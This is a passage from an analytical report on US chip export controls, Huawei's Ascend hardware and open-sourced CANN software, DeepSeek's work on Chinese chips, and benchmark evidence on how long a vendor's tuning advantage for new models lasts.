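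Beijing's complaints about the controls are harder to interpret. Smith thinks they show that the controls hurt, because Beijing would otherwise welcome the help for Chinese chip makers. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) argues instead that the American ban had been doing what Beijing wanted. It says China banned purchases of Nvidia's chips after Washington allowed H20 sales because Beijing cares most about its domestic champions. Both could be partly right, because a ban can protect Huawei's market while leaving Chinese AI labs short of chips.

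DeepSeek may be an example of chip supply mattering more than tuning. Shan and Patel expect it to run mainly on Huawei's stack by 2027 or 2028, but they also say it "cannot buy the compute it needs".

### Where these authors differ

A Just Security article favours renting computing power to Chinese customers through American cloud services over selling them chips, since the owner of a data centre keeps control of it. Feith wants Congress to restrict such rentals, arguing that China gets most of the strategic benefit wherever the chips are.

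ChinaTalk asks whether the dispute over chip sales is a "red herring" compared with the sale of chipmaking equipment. It argues that China could not make even its current small number of advanced chips without foreign tools that Washington could control. It also doubts that a lead in cyberweapons would last as long as Patel's argument seems to require, because armed forces can adapt by disconnecting important systems and dividing their networks.

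AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes a compromise in which American companies could sell China chips no better than those it already makes in commercial quantities, and the United States would limit the number sold to preserve its lead in computing power. Nvidia could compete with Huawei for Chinese developers without giving them a better chip, although each sale would still add to China's total computing power.

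Someone can also think tuning is portable and still oppose controls. Portability removes one reason for selling chips to China, the hope of keeping its developers on CUDA, but it doesn't establish that a lead in computing power is worth the cost of defending it. Brookings opposes wider controls without relying on lock-in. It argues that models a few months behind the best are good enough for most businesses, that a country gains more from cheap, widespread use, and that controls on third countries would cut American companies off from foreign markets. Wildeford, by contrast, thinks computing platforms are hard to leave and supports controls anyway.

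## The case for building a Chinese stack around Chinese chips

While the American debate over chip sales is about what Washington should let China buy, Huawei and DeepSeek assume that China can't rely on buying the best chips. They think a country in that position should design its models, software and large chip systems together, so that the whole performs better than the individual chips would suggest.

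ifeng's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026), a Chinese commentary, dates this way of thinking to May 2019, when the United States put Huawei on its entity list, which restricts exports of American technology to the companies on it. Until then, using the world's most mature chips and software had simply been good business. In 2020 Washington also limited Huawei's access to chips made abroad, and a secure supply became a question of survival. Beijing had wanted a self-sufficient semiconductor industry since the mid-2010s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply* (2025). Chow and Chen, in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*, call technological self-reliance a top national priority.

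### Joining weaker chips into one large machine

Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, explained the company's hardware strategy at its annual conference in September 2025. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025) expects mainland China to lag in chip manufacturing for "a relatively long time", so its computing power has to come from the manufacturing processes it can use. Because Huawei lacks access to advanced processes, it decided to make its breakthroughs "by combining chips". It began work in 2019 on UnifiedBus, which links the chips together. Xu accepted that DeepSeek had found ways to train models with much less computing power, but he still expected more advanced AI to need a massive amount.

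The main product of this strategy is the SuperPoD, a group of cabinets full of chips that software can treat as one computer. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD holds up to 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips in 160 cabinets. Xu said it had 56.8 times as many processors as the NVL144, a system Nvidia planned for 2026, and 6.7 times the computing power. By those figures, each Nvidia processor is about 8.5 times as powerful as an Ascend chip. The comparison doesn't show which approach is cheaper, since a customer could also buy several NVL144s, and Huawei's machine takes up 1,000 square metres.

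Huawei's argument for large SuperPoDs is that chips in ordinary clusters spend too much time waiting for one another. 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026) republishes the company's account of a keynote by David Wang, another of Huawei's rotating chairmen. Wang said that communication takes up more than 40% of training time in a conventional cluster of 100,000 chips. In a Huawei simulation, a cluster made of SuperPoDs with about 4,000 chips each used 2.75 times as much of its arithmetic capacity as one made of eight-chip servers. If communication took 40% of the time, removing all of it would make training only 1.67 times as fast. For a gain of 2.75 times, communication would have to take at least 64% of the time, or the SuperPoDs would have to save time in some other way. The simulation also covers only training, and chips communicate differently during inference.

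Wang announced that the next decode and training chip, the Ascend 960DT, would be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. A SuperPoD of 4,096 Ascend 960 chips should match the rated FP8 speed of the Atlas 950 with half as many chips. New optical parts, placed close to the processors, cut the number of optical units from 48,000 to 5,500. Huawei says this saves more than 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts per chip. Connecting many weaker chips uses a lot of power, so this saving matters more to Huawei than to a company that needs fewer chips for the same job.

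Huawei has also changed the chips themselves to suit the software. Liao Heng, its chief semiconductor scientist, told a developer conference in May 2026 that Ascend's chip, system, cluster and software architectures should be closely coordinated, as 张 (2026) reports. For example, Huawei reduced the smallest amount of memory a chip can fetch at a time from 512 bytes in earlier Ascend chips to 128 in the 950. A program that needs a single 128-byte item therefore no longer has to fetch four times as much data as necessary. This should help models such as DeepSeek-V4, which pick scattered entries out of a long cache. The 950 also supports a second style of programming for small, irregular tasks, which earlier Ascend chips handled poorly.

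The 950 supports the common FP8 and FP4 formats as well as Huawei's own 8-bit format, HiF8. Xu says HiF8 is nearly as precise as a 16-bit format and as efficient as FP8. A model that depended on HiF8 would be harder to move to Nvidia's chips, but developers can avoid this by using FP8 or FP4 instead.

### Why Huawei opened CANN

For years, Huawei's software was the weakest part of this plan. In ChinaTalk's account of the period before CANN was open, an intern called six months of work on the Ascend 910B "a road full of pitfalls". The intern could rarely find solutions online and needed help from Huawei's engineers to solve some problems. Another developer complained in 2024 that Huawei had to optimise any public model heavily before it would run on Ascend, and that the work was slow. Huawei sent engineers to Baidu, iFlytek and Tencent to help rewrite CUDA code, much as Nvidia had done with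 its early customers.

This method doesn't scale well when demand jumps, as it did after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Xu says Huawei's teams worked closely together until the end of April so that Ascend's inference could keep up with customers' needs. Customers also raised many problems with the chips and software. Huawei responded on 5 August 2025 by announcing that it would make its money from AI hardware and open most of the software by the end of the year. It promised open interfaces for CANN's compiler and virtual instruction set, and full source code for the rest of CANN.

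Huawei can afford to open its software because it sells hardware. An outside engineer who fixes a slow kernel makes Huawei's chips more useful, and Huawei loses no software revenue. Nvidia also gives CUDA away, but keeps its source code closed. DIGITIMES explains Huawei's "silicon black soil" slogan similarly, as infrastructure on which other companies can build their applications. Huawei wants its Ascend chips to be able to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026).

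In Huawei's *Ascend* (2025), the head of its Ascend business announced a technical steering committee for CANN and promised outside developers 30,000 development boards and 1,500 petaflops of computing power a year. That is roughly the rated output of five of the 384-chip systems Huawei was then selling. By February 2026, Huawei said it had fully open-sourced CANN. Wang reported in September 2026 that outside developers outnumbered Huawei's own for the first time, at 61% of the total, and that the community had more than 5,200 monthly active members. These figures suggest that opening CANN attracted developers, but they don't measure how much of the difficult work Huawei's engineers still do.

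### Making Ascend work with PyTorch

Most AI developers write for PyTorch, not directly in CUDA or CANN, and PyTorch uses Nvidia's chips by default. Huawei's adapter, torch_npu, uses PrivateUse1, a slot that PyTorch reserves for outside hardware makers, to pass each operation to CANN instead of CUDA. A developer can then keep most of a program written for Nvidia's chips.

An adapter's weakness is that other people control the software it plugs into. A Huawei engineer cited by ChinaTalk explained that PyTorch's developers didn't automatically test their changes on hardware whose support sat outside the main code, so an update could break Ascend support. Developers also complained about incompatible versions and extensions that didn't work. Huawei joined the PyTorch Foundation as a premier member in 2023, which gave it a seat on the governing board. By September 2026, according to Wang, Ascend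 had become the first Chinese platform that developers could install directly from PyTorch's website. That removes an obstacle for newcomers, but they still need each new PyTorch feature to work well on Ascend.

Huawei has also backed ONNX, a common file format for models. It lets a developer train a model on Nvidia's chips, export it and run it on Ascend, although some operations don't export correctly. Huawei can therefore compete for a lab's inference work without persuading the lab to stop training on Nvidia's chips.

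### From first-day support to DeepSeek's own libraries

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, was an early test of whether a new model could run on Chinese chips without a long delay. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek’s new AI model debuts with support for China-native chips and CANN* (2025) reports that Huawei's CANN team published instructions for running the model, and the developers of vLLM's Ascend version added the special operators the model needed. DeepSeek published kernels in both CUDA and TileLang, and recommended TileLang for experiments.

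DeepSeek called V3.2-Exp an intermediate step towards its next architecture. The same arrangement worked for V4 in April 2026, when Huawei's engineers explained their adaptation in a livestream hours after the release. The software was ready, but Chow and Chen also report DeepSeek's warning that capacity for V4 would be limited until Huawei shipped 950PR systems in large numbers later that year.

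DeepSeek took on much more of the work itself on 30 September 2026. It released TileLang for Ascend together with Ascend versions of the libraries it had already published for Nvidia's chips:

| Library | What it does |
|---|---|
| DeepGEMM | Matrix multiplication |
| DeepEP | Communication across many chips |
| FlashMLA | Sparse attention for long contexts |
| DeepSelect | Fast selection of data |
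| TileKernels | Number-by-number calculations and memory operations |

龙 quotes DeepSeek's announcement in *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”，性能接近硬件上限*. DeepSeek argues that an independent Chinese software ecosystem first needs a general programming language that is simple to use and can still reach the limits of the hardware. It says the libraries came close to those limits in several key tests. It also says it worked with Huawei on a 128-chip system based on the Ascend 950, and 杨 reports that DeepSeek hopes the release will serve as an example for makers of other AI chips.

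According to 虎嗅网's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), a developer can use one set of Python commands for both vendors' chips, so there is less code to rewrite and debug. Other vendors' chips would need their own versions of the libraries, so 雷峰网's *DeepSeek 开源算子工具大礼包，联手华为昇腾，手撕 CUDA 绑定！* overstates the release by promising one set of code for all chips. On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek also published DeepInfer, the inference software it uses to serve V4.1-Flash on Ascend.

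### What Huawei and DeepSeek each get

Shan and Patel describe an exchange in which Huawei supplies the chips and the native software beneath TileLang, and DeepSeek supplies demanding models and engineers who can make them run well on those chips. Huawei has its own Pangu models, but in Shan and Patel's view it has no leading lab that could prove its chips' worth by using them. DeepSeek needs Huawei because it cannot buy enough computing power elsewhere.

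This exchange could help Huawei with a problem that shipping more chips cannot solve. In 2025, Tom's Hardware described Ascend as stuck at the start of the loop that had helped Nvidia, because it had too few users to attract tuning work and its poor software kept new users away. One large customer with excellent kernel engineers can do work that would otherwise take a large community of developers, and then publish it for everyone. ifeng therefore argues that model companies have gone from buying chips to helping build the ecosystem around them.

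Chip makers can also learn from such a customer. According to ifeng, the investor and AI entrepreneur Kai-Fu Lee said that Nvidia's Jensen Huang once visited DeepSeek to ask its young engineers for advice about a bottleneck in moving data. Lee gave no date for the visit. The story fits DeepSeek's published advice to chip makers and suggests that Huawei now gets a kind of feedback that Nvidia also valued.

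DeepSeek's experience with training shows how much the partners had to fix. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had persuaded DeepSeek to train its planned R2 model on Ascend chips. According to Tom's Hardware's summary, DeepSeek gave up because of unstable performance, slow links between chips and the limits of CANN. It went back to Nvidia for training and kept Ascend for inference. DeepSeek never confirmed this. A year later, analysts told AP that Chinese companies still often trained models on American chips (*Huawei unveils new chip technologies*, 2026). Wang counted more than 40 models trained on Ascend from the start, but that count doesn't measure how advanced they are. The case for a complete Chinese stack is so far stronger for inference than for training.

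### Too many Chinese chips that don't work alike

The most obvious objection within China is that there isn't one Chinese stack. Cambricon, Hygon and Moore Threads all have their own software, and kernels tuned for Ascend don't run on their chips. When V3.2-Exp came out, Cambricon adapted its own version of vLLM and Hygon used its own toolkit, so several teams solved the same problem separately. Adapting ten models to five platforms one by one would take 50 jobs. With a common interface, it would take 15, one for each model and one for each platform. Engineers would still have to tune the important kernels for each chip.

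Even Huawei's own chips vary. Lockwood lists versions of the 950DT with 28, 32 or 36 matrix cores and with 96 or 144 gigabytes of memory. Shan and Patel explain that only some processor dies and memory stacks meet the full specification, so Huawei pairs weaker dies with weaker memory and sells them as separate products. A kernel that divides its work evenly among 36 cores has to divide it differently for 28.

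Chinese companies have formed alliances to reduce this duplication. Huawei, Biren, Enflame, Moore Threads and others founded the Model-Chip Ecosystem Innovation Alliance in the summer of 2025. It aims to standardize model formats, definitions of operations and interfaces to frameworks, so that a developer could write a program once in PyTorch and run it on any member's chip. Tom's Hardware considers this kind of standardization more realistic than a single low-level platform, because the chips' internal designs differ too much. A second group, the AI committee of the Shanghai General Chamber of Commerce, brings hardware and software makers together to apply AI in industry.

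The members' interests also differ. Huawei had the most mature hardware and opened CANN early, which according to Tom's Hardware made it the default foundation for the others. A shared foundation would reduce fragmentation, but Huawei's competitors would then depend on software that Huawei largely directs. According to ifeng, enthusiasm for banding together also peaked in 2019, but the results were disappointing because each company still looked for the best computing power it could get.

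So far, open projects seem to have done more than formal alliances to give Chinese chips a common software layer. Huawei, Cambricon and Hygon all brought V3.2-Exp to their chips within a short time, and at least the first two started from vLLM. Moore Threads has its own version of TileLang. This route suits developers because they already know the tools. But Nvidia's customers also use PyTorch and vLLM, so these tools make Chinese chips easier to adopt without making it hard to switch back to Nvidia.

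### Companies that would rather buy Nvidia

Many Chinese AI companies have preferred Nvidia's chips when free to choose. An engineer who works on AI infrastructure told ifeng that adapting a model closely to each chip greatly increases the workload. The commentary concedes that model companies tend to choose mature hardware and software. Alibaba and Baidu design their own AI chips but continued to buy large numbers of Nvidia's H20s in 2025.

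Supporters of a Chinese stack reply that a slower chip can be the better choice if its supply is more dependable. 虎嗅网 argues that one export licence isn't enough for a company that has to plan training runs, data centres and hiring years ahead. Washington has allowed limited H200 exports since February 2026, but in the quarter to July those exports brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Nvidia told investors that its difficulty serving Chinese data centres was helping competitors gain customers and developers.

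This reply works only if Huawei can supply enough chips. Xu said in autumn 2026 that, on the figures Huawei could gather, Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in China, though he gave no market shares. He also said that Ascend supply fell far short of domestic demand and that Huawei had no plans for a full expansion abroad. Quoted prices for the 950DT had risen by 20% to 50% in two months, mainly because memory cost more. Liang (2026) reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China, but Nvidia's H200 supply gap* that the older 910C had also sold out and that Chinese chips still could not fully replace the H200.

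The shortage also makes a unified stack harder to build. Customers who can't get enough Ascend chips turn to other Chinese suppliers, as ByteDance has done with GPUs from Iluvatar CoreX, and each additional supplier adds another platform to tune for. Xu asked Huawei's own suppliers to be faster and produce more.

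## How long a tuning advantage lasts

Huang's warning and the Chinese plan both rest on the assumption that a model tuned first for one vendor's chips stays faster on them long enough to matter. DeepSeek-V4 is the closest thing to a test of this. Huawei had weeks to prepare for the model, while Nvidia and its main American rival in AI chips, AMD, reportedly had no early access.

### DeepSeek's head start for Huawei

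AI developers normally show Nvidia and AMD a major new model before releasing it, so that the chip makers can tune their software for it. In February 2026 Reuters reported that DeepSeek had not done so for V4. According to two people familiar with the matter, it had instead given Huawei and other Chinese chip makers a head start of several weeks. Reuters could not establish why. Ben Bajarin, who runs the research firm Creative Strategies, thought the decision was probably part of a Chinese government effort to put American hardware at a disadvantage in China. He expected little effect on Nvidia and AMD, because most companies don't run DeepSeek's models.

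V4 was due around the Lunar New Year but came out on 24 April, so Huawei's head start may have grown to two months or more.

The test is flawed, though, because Nvidia's customers still benefited from tuning that DeepSeek had done itself. DeepSeek withheld V4 from Nvidia, whose engineers may not have seen it, but DeepSeek's own engineers know Nvidia's chips very well and published CUDA kernels for the model's attention and expert layers. A senior Trump administration official also told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips. The developers of the serving engine SGLang had some contact with DeepSeek too, since LMSYS thanks the company for its "Day-0 collaboration".

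### What worked on release day

Shan and colleagues tried V4-Pro on every system they could get running. The table combines their findings for Nvidia and AMD with their reading of Huawei's documentation:

| Chips | Software | Result in the first days |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200, B300 and GB200 | vLLM and SGLang | Worked, mostly without major problems |
| Nvidia Blackwell | TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's own engine | Rejected the model, then produced invalid text |
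| Huawei Ascend | CANN | Worked, and ran part of DeepSeek's own service |
| AMD MI355X | SGLang | 1 to 2 tokens per second per user |
| AMD MI355X | ATOM, AMD's own engine | Served one user at a time |

The open engines also supported advanced setups on Nvidia's chips almost at once. On release day, vLLM could run prefill and decode on separate machines in a GB200 NVL72, which in some configurations gave up to five times the performance of a B200 server. On a B200 server, LMSYS measured about 199 tokens a second for a single user of V4-Pro with a short context, and 180 with a 900,000-token context.

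Neither Nvidia nor AMD had early access, yet only Nvidia had fast, working software. The missing weeks may have hurt AMD, but they can't explain why it did worse than Nvidia. The more likely reason is that vLLM, SGLang and DeepSeek's published kernels were all written for CUDA first. TensorRT-LLM's failure supports this explanation, because it ran on the same chips as the engines that worked.

Huawei's result was a real change from DeepSeek's V3 and R1 releases, when only Nvidia's software worked on the first day. But when Shan and colleagues described the V4 release, they had not yet published a speed comparison between Ascend and Nvidia's chips, so we cannot tell from the episode whether early access made V4 faster on Ascend. Nvidia's customers did not have to wait for V4, even though Huawei had early access.

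Shan and colleagues count CANN and CUDA as the only two platforms with Day-0 support, but TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists Huawei, Cambricon, Hygon, Moore Threads, MetaX, Baidu's Kunlunxin, Alibaba's T-Head and Iluvatar CoreX. For the last four, it mentions only V4-Flash, which has about a sixth as many parameters as V4-Pro.

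The two counts are probably based on different standards. TrendForce relays what the vendors announced and gives no speeds. LMSYS listed AMD among the hardware that SGLang supported at launch, yet AMD users got only a token or two per second. A vendor can truthfully announce support once a model runs at all, even slowly. The Chinese announcements still matter because, according to TrendForce, chips other than Nvidia's used to lag by months. Cambricon built its version on vLLM, and Moore Threads used FlagOS, a software stack it adapted with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Shared software lets a small vendor get a model running quickly, even if tuning takes longer.

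### AMD's first 26 days

SemiAnalysis's InferenceX benchmark tracks what happened next. It repeatedly runs the same model on the same chips as the software changes, mostly with public software and settings that any customer could copy. Each run uses a fixed number of simultaneous users and records throughput per chip and speed per user. In the main V4 test, each request had a prompt of 8,192 tokens and an answer of 1,024. Because the chips stayed the same, any improvement had to come from software, settings or a different number format.

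SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* reports that AMD's throughput rose 110-fold in 26 days, from 20 to 2,256 tokens a second per chip. That comparison uses eight simultaneous users on the first date and 256 on the last, and larger batches raise throughput by themselves. With the number of users held at 64, the gain was about 14-fold:

| Date in 2026 | Tokens per second per chip, 64 users | Tokens per second per user | Main changes since the previous run |
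|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April | 67 | 0.9 | First working version, in FP8 |
| 2 May | 360 | 5.2 | FP4 expert weights; attention kernels in TileLang |
| 4 May | 456 | 6.9 | Fused kernels for compressing the cache |
| 10 May | 803 | 14.8 | AMD's own kernels for the connections between layers |
| 21 May | 960 | 16.8 | New expert kernels; attention in Triton; fused routing |

The gain was 17-fold with eight users and 19-fold with 32, on the same chips. Such large gains were possible because the first version ran much of the model on slow, general-purpose PyTorch code. AMD's engineers replaced that code piece by piece with kernels written for the chip.

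In the first step, from 25 April to 2 May, throughput rose more than fivefold, but some of that gain may have come from the move from FP8 to FP4. The format change alone could at most double the speed, so better kernels contributed a factor of at least 2.7.

Customers received this work in stages. It took 31 sets of code changes, made mainly by four engineers in a separate branch of SGLang. The first batch reached the standard version on 18 May. SemiAnalysis expected the standard version to stay about ten times slower than the branch until the rest followed.

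In late May, a B200 server was still about five times as fast as an MI355X server at speeds of 15 to 30 tokens a second per user. Hardware explains little of that gap. The MI355X has the same memory bandwidth as the B200, 60% more memory and 12% more arithmetic speed. Only its links to other chips are slower, at 576 gigabytes a second compared with 900. SemiAnalysis concluded that AMD lacked software, and thought AMD could realistically catch up with the B200 server within a couple of weeks.

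### The leader was moving too

Nvidia's systems also got faster. On release day, B200 chips running vLLM produced about 300,000 tokens a second per megawatt of data-centre power, at 50 tokens a second per user. By 5 June they produced nearly 500,000. Each B200 accounts for about 2.17 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other overheads, so output per chip rose from roughly 650 to almost 1,100 tokens a second. Shan and colleagues attribute the whole gain to software, specifically fused expert kernels such as MegaMoE, wider expert parallelism, better use of FP4 weights and better scheduling.

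If Nvidia's engineers had been able to do the same six weeks of work before the release, B200 customers using vLLM would have started with about 1.7 times the throughput. That is a rough estimate of what early access might have been worth, and it depends on the engine. On the B300, MegaMoE and a smaller expert group made SGLang three times as fast in less than a week.

The performance AMD had to match therefore kept rising, and AMD took longer to catch up than SemiAnalysis had forecast. The later results come from AgentX, a newer InferenceX test. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes the test as a replay of real coding sessions, which started from 393 anonymised sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The median request to V4 contained 88,000 tokens and the median answer only 413. Most of each prompt repeats earlier turns, so the result depends heavily on how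 well the system stores and retrieves the KV cache.

| Date in 2026 | Test with V4-Pro | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Short, single requests, per chip | B200 about five times as fast |
| Before 21 August | Coding sessions, per dollar | MI355X with SGLang level with B200 with vLLM |
| After 21 August | Coding sessions, per dollar | B200 ahead |
| Late November | Coding sessions, per chip | MI355X ahead by 8% to 30% |

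The August reversal described in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* came from improvements to vLLM by Nvidia and Inferact, a company founded by vLLM's developers. The ranking also depended on the engine, since a B200 running SGLang was already ahead of the MI355X before the reversal.

The November figures come from SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T*, a comparison page for an updated version of the model. AMD's lead over the B200 was 30% at 80 tokens a second per user, 8% at 136 and 18% at 192. The B200 still produced more per megawatt at the two faster settings. AMD was slightly ahead of the newer B300 at the two slower settings and behind it at the fastest.

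AMD thus took four to seven months to match the B200 on this model, depending on the measure. This estimate is rough because the tests changed along the way, but it is much longer than the month suggested by the 110-fold headline and much shorter than the life of a chip.

### Each model and workload starts a new race

AMD's success with V4 did not carry over to other models. SemiAnalysis reported in *AMD MI355X Qwen3.5 397B-A17B Inference* that AMD had raised its throughput on Alibaba's Qwen3.5 by up to 19 times in three months. But in the August coding test, Quilici and colleagues found Nvidia more than 20 times ahead on the same model when both ran SGLang at 90 tokens a second per user. On GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, Nvidia's cost advantage with SGLang was up to fivefold, although AMD did much better with its own engine.

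Tuning for one kind of request can also help little with another. By July, AMD had used ATOM to catch up with the B200 on the Chinese model MiniMax M3, but it was far behind in the coding test a month later. Quilici and colleagues blame AMD's managers for rewarding work on short, single requests. They also attribute the gap to AMD's software, which long lacked a function for copying many pieces of a long conversation's cache between the chip and the server's ordinary memory in one batch. vLLM therefore had to copy them one after another.

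Nvidia's older chips can also lose their tuning advantage when a new model comes out. Hopper ran DeepSeek-R1 well for years because engineers kept improving its kernels, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX*. Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot, needs new kernels on Hopper, and nobody had written them. An owner of Nvidia chips can therefore lose the benefit of Nvidia's ecosystem because engineers have moved on to a newer generation of chips.

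The most thorough tuning tends to be the hardest to reuse. SemiAnalysis tested TileRT, an engine that compiles a model's whole decode step into a single, continuously running kernel. Running GLM-5.1 with an 8,000-token prompt, TileRT on eight B200s generated 340 tokens a second for one user. The best conventional result was 181, on a GB300 NVL72. But developers have to plan memory use, division of work and communication in advance for each model, and a new attention or routing design invalidates much of that plan. In August, TileRT's public version supported only GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and newer models had already replaced all three.

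Rivals can close a tuning advantage on one model within months, but a vendor whose chips get every new model first may still be ahead most of the time. If the second vendor needs four months to catch up, the first is ahead for a third of the time when models stay popular for a year, and for two thirds when they stay popular for only six months.

### What engineers cannot tune away

Some gaps, such as those in memory capacity, persist however good the software becomes. The B300 has about 50% more HBM than the B200, and because both must hold the same model weights, the B300 has roughly twice as much room left for the cache. In the coding test, a B300 server with 384 simultaneous sessions found 91% of the cached tokens it needed in HBM. A B200 server with only 196 sessions found 73% there and fetched nearly 20% from the server's ordinary memory. Software reduced the effect of the shortage but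 did not remove it. After allowing for the B300's higher price, Quilici and colleagues found the two servers' performance quite similar.

The MI355X's larger memory gave AMD a similar advantage with Kimi K3. Even at half a byte per parameter, K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes. A server with eight MI355Xs has 2.3 terabytes of HBM, but one with eight B200s has only 1.44, which leaves almost no room for anything else. Operators therefore had to split K3 across several B200 servers. One method gives each server some of the layers, but it did not work with vLLM's multi-token drafting until shortly before the August report, so B200 performance was poor. Fixing the drafting did not remove the need for several B200 servers.

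The links between chips are a third limit. In June the GB300 NVL72 was the fastest system on V4-Pro at every speed that Shan and colleagues examined with drafting switched on. That advantage comes from linking 72 chips, and AMD's software cannot make up for connecting only eight MI355Xs. On the coding test in early October, SemiAnalysis recorded 23% to 86% more throughput per chip for the GB300 than for the MI355X. The exact gap is uncertain because, when prefill and decode run on separate groups of chips, the benchmark divides the output by the number of chips in only one group.

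Good links between chips also need tuned software to be useful. On MiniMax M3, ordinary B200 and B300 servers delivered more performance per dollar than Nvidia's rack systems, partly because nobody had written good kernels for spreading that model across a rack.

New chips can reopen a gap that software has closed. By the time AMD matched the B200, Nvidia was relying on newer chips to stay ahead. Nvidia says its Vera Rubin NVL72 delivers up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB300 NVL72 on V4-Pro, at 160 tokens a second per user. This is a vendor's figure for one demanding speed, and the typical gain is probably smaller.

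### DeepSeek on Google's TPUs

A model's shape could create a more lasting advantage, as Dylan Patel suggested when he said that TPUs run DeepSeek's models badly. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports the first independent TPU results on InferenceX, but they are for Qwen3.5 rather than a DeepSeek model, so they do not settle the matter. At 100 tokens a second per user, Google's TPUv7 cost $0.181 per million tokens, against $0.222 for the B200 and $0.276 for the B300. At 20 tokens a second, the TPUv7 delivered about 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200.

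These results apply to FP8 without drafting or separate prefill machines. Nvidia keeps the lead when its chips use FP4, which the TPUv7 has no circuits for. Still, the results show that open models don't always run badly on TPUs, because a Chinese model written for ordinary PyTorch software ran competitively after Google's engineers had spent hundreds of hours on it.

For DeepSeek, Ibarra and colleagues report only measurements of individual operations. Merging two exchanges between chips saved about 80 microseconds in each of V3's 58 expert layers, or 4.6 milliseconds per step. Moving some of the routing work to a different part of the chip cut another operation from 146 to 137 microseconds. Google's engineers have evidently worked on DeepSeek's models, but these numbers don't measure how fast a whole model runs or how that speed compares with an Nvidia chip's.

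The dimensions partly support Patel's claim. The TPUv7's matrix unit is 256 numbers wide, and software has to fill any unused width with zeros. V3's attention compares vectors of 192 numbers, so that multiplication can use at most 75% of the unit. Llama 3 8B's vectors have 128 numbers, so it can use only half. Nvidia's chips work with smaller blocks and waste much less of their capacity. The loss matters mainly in prefill.

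V4 has a different attention design, however, and its expert layers fit the TPU well because the width of V4-Pro's experts and the length of its token vectors both divide evenly by 256. The network may also be less of a problem than Patel suggests. Ibarra and colleagues say their unpublished tests found that, in many cases, the small messages experts exchange had shorter delays on Google's network than on Nvidia's, even though data on Google's may have to pass through several chips.

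A model's dimensions probably affect how long tuning takes more than they affect its final speed. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that a model whose dimensions suit the TPU needs weeks of work, while one with a poor fit needs new kernels before it can reach parity. They think it makes sense for Google to start with models that fit, and name Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 as the next ones. A poorly fitting model may therefore stay slow because engineers keep putting it off.

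### What shortens the lag

Portable kernel languages helped AMD most at the beginning. Its engineers had V4's attention running in TileLang five days after the release, well before they had finished kernels tuned for the MI355X. With TileLang, they didn't have to start from scratch, but most of the 31 changes were still specific to AMD's chips.

Google is making a similar change one layer higher. Its older software translated PyTorch models into JAX, Google's own framework, and the translation caused many problems. The replacement, TorchTPU, plugs into PyTorch through the same reserved slot that Huawei's adapter uses, so vLLM and SGLang can reuse most of their model code and scheduling on TPUs. Engineers still have to write the most important kernels specifically for the TPU.

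AI systems that write code could shorten the lag further. Bajarin told Reuters that they were cutting the time needed to make software run well on a chip "from months to weeks". *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) reports that Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of compute, used Claude over a weekend to get the company's internal inference software running on AMD's chips. Shan, Nishball and Xie also use AI agents to fix bugs that stop new models from running on the day they are released, and say this has become increasingly easy.

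The software was running within a weekend, but no speeds were reported, and V4's first days on the MI355X showed that software can run and still be far from well tuned. According to SemiAnalysis's report on TileRT, AI agents speed up tuning when they can work within a known template, but new ways of restructuring a calculation still require expert judgement. A single giant kernel also makes it harder for an agent to find which part is slow.

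AI agents may help most where chips are already plentiful, because each agent has to run its code on real hardware. An AMD engineer who works on multi-server inference used to need a couple of servers for testing, but can now direct dozens of agents. AMD was adding 2,000 MI355Xs for its developers in July and planned about 6,000 more chips later in the year, but its engineers would still have less than a tenth of the capacity that Nvidia's engineers have.

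That could limit the benefit for Huawei, whose customers already want more Ascend chips than it can supply. But Shan, Nishball and Xie think AMD is well placed to use agents because most of its kernels and its compiler are open for the agents to read. Huawei gained the same advantage when it opened CANN.

### Laboratories that use several kinds of chip

DeepSeek has served V4 partly on Huawei's chips since the day it launched. Anthropic uses chips from a wider range of companies, including Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD. In late 2025, Patel, Xie and Nishball wrote in *TPUv7* that Claude Opus 4.5 ran mostly on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, counting training and inference together. Patel later told Sequoia Capital that Anthropic trained mainly on TPUs and used Trainium and GPUs for much of its inference.

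In July 2026, AMD announced that Anthropic would deploy up to two gigawatts of AMD's next-generation chips. Converge Digest reports that Anthropic already used AMD's MI355X and that the first gigawatt should start arriving in the first half of 2027. The companies will also use Claude to tune Anthropic's workloads for AMD's chips and speed up work on AMD's software, according to Tom's Hardware.

Anthropic uses several kinds of chip, but its models may not run equally well on all of them. Brown said that a range of hardware lets the company "map the right workloads to the right hardware", which suggests that each chip is better at some jobs than others. Patel says OpenAI's earlier models suited Hopper and its newer ones suit Blackwell, and that moving them to TPUs could be a terrible decision.

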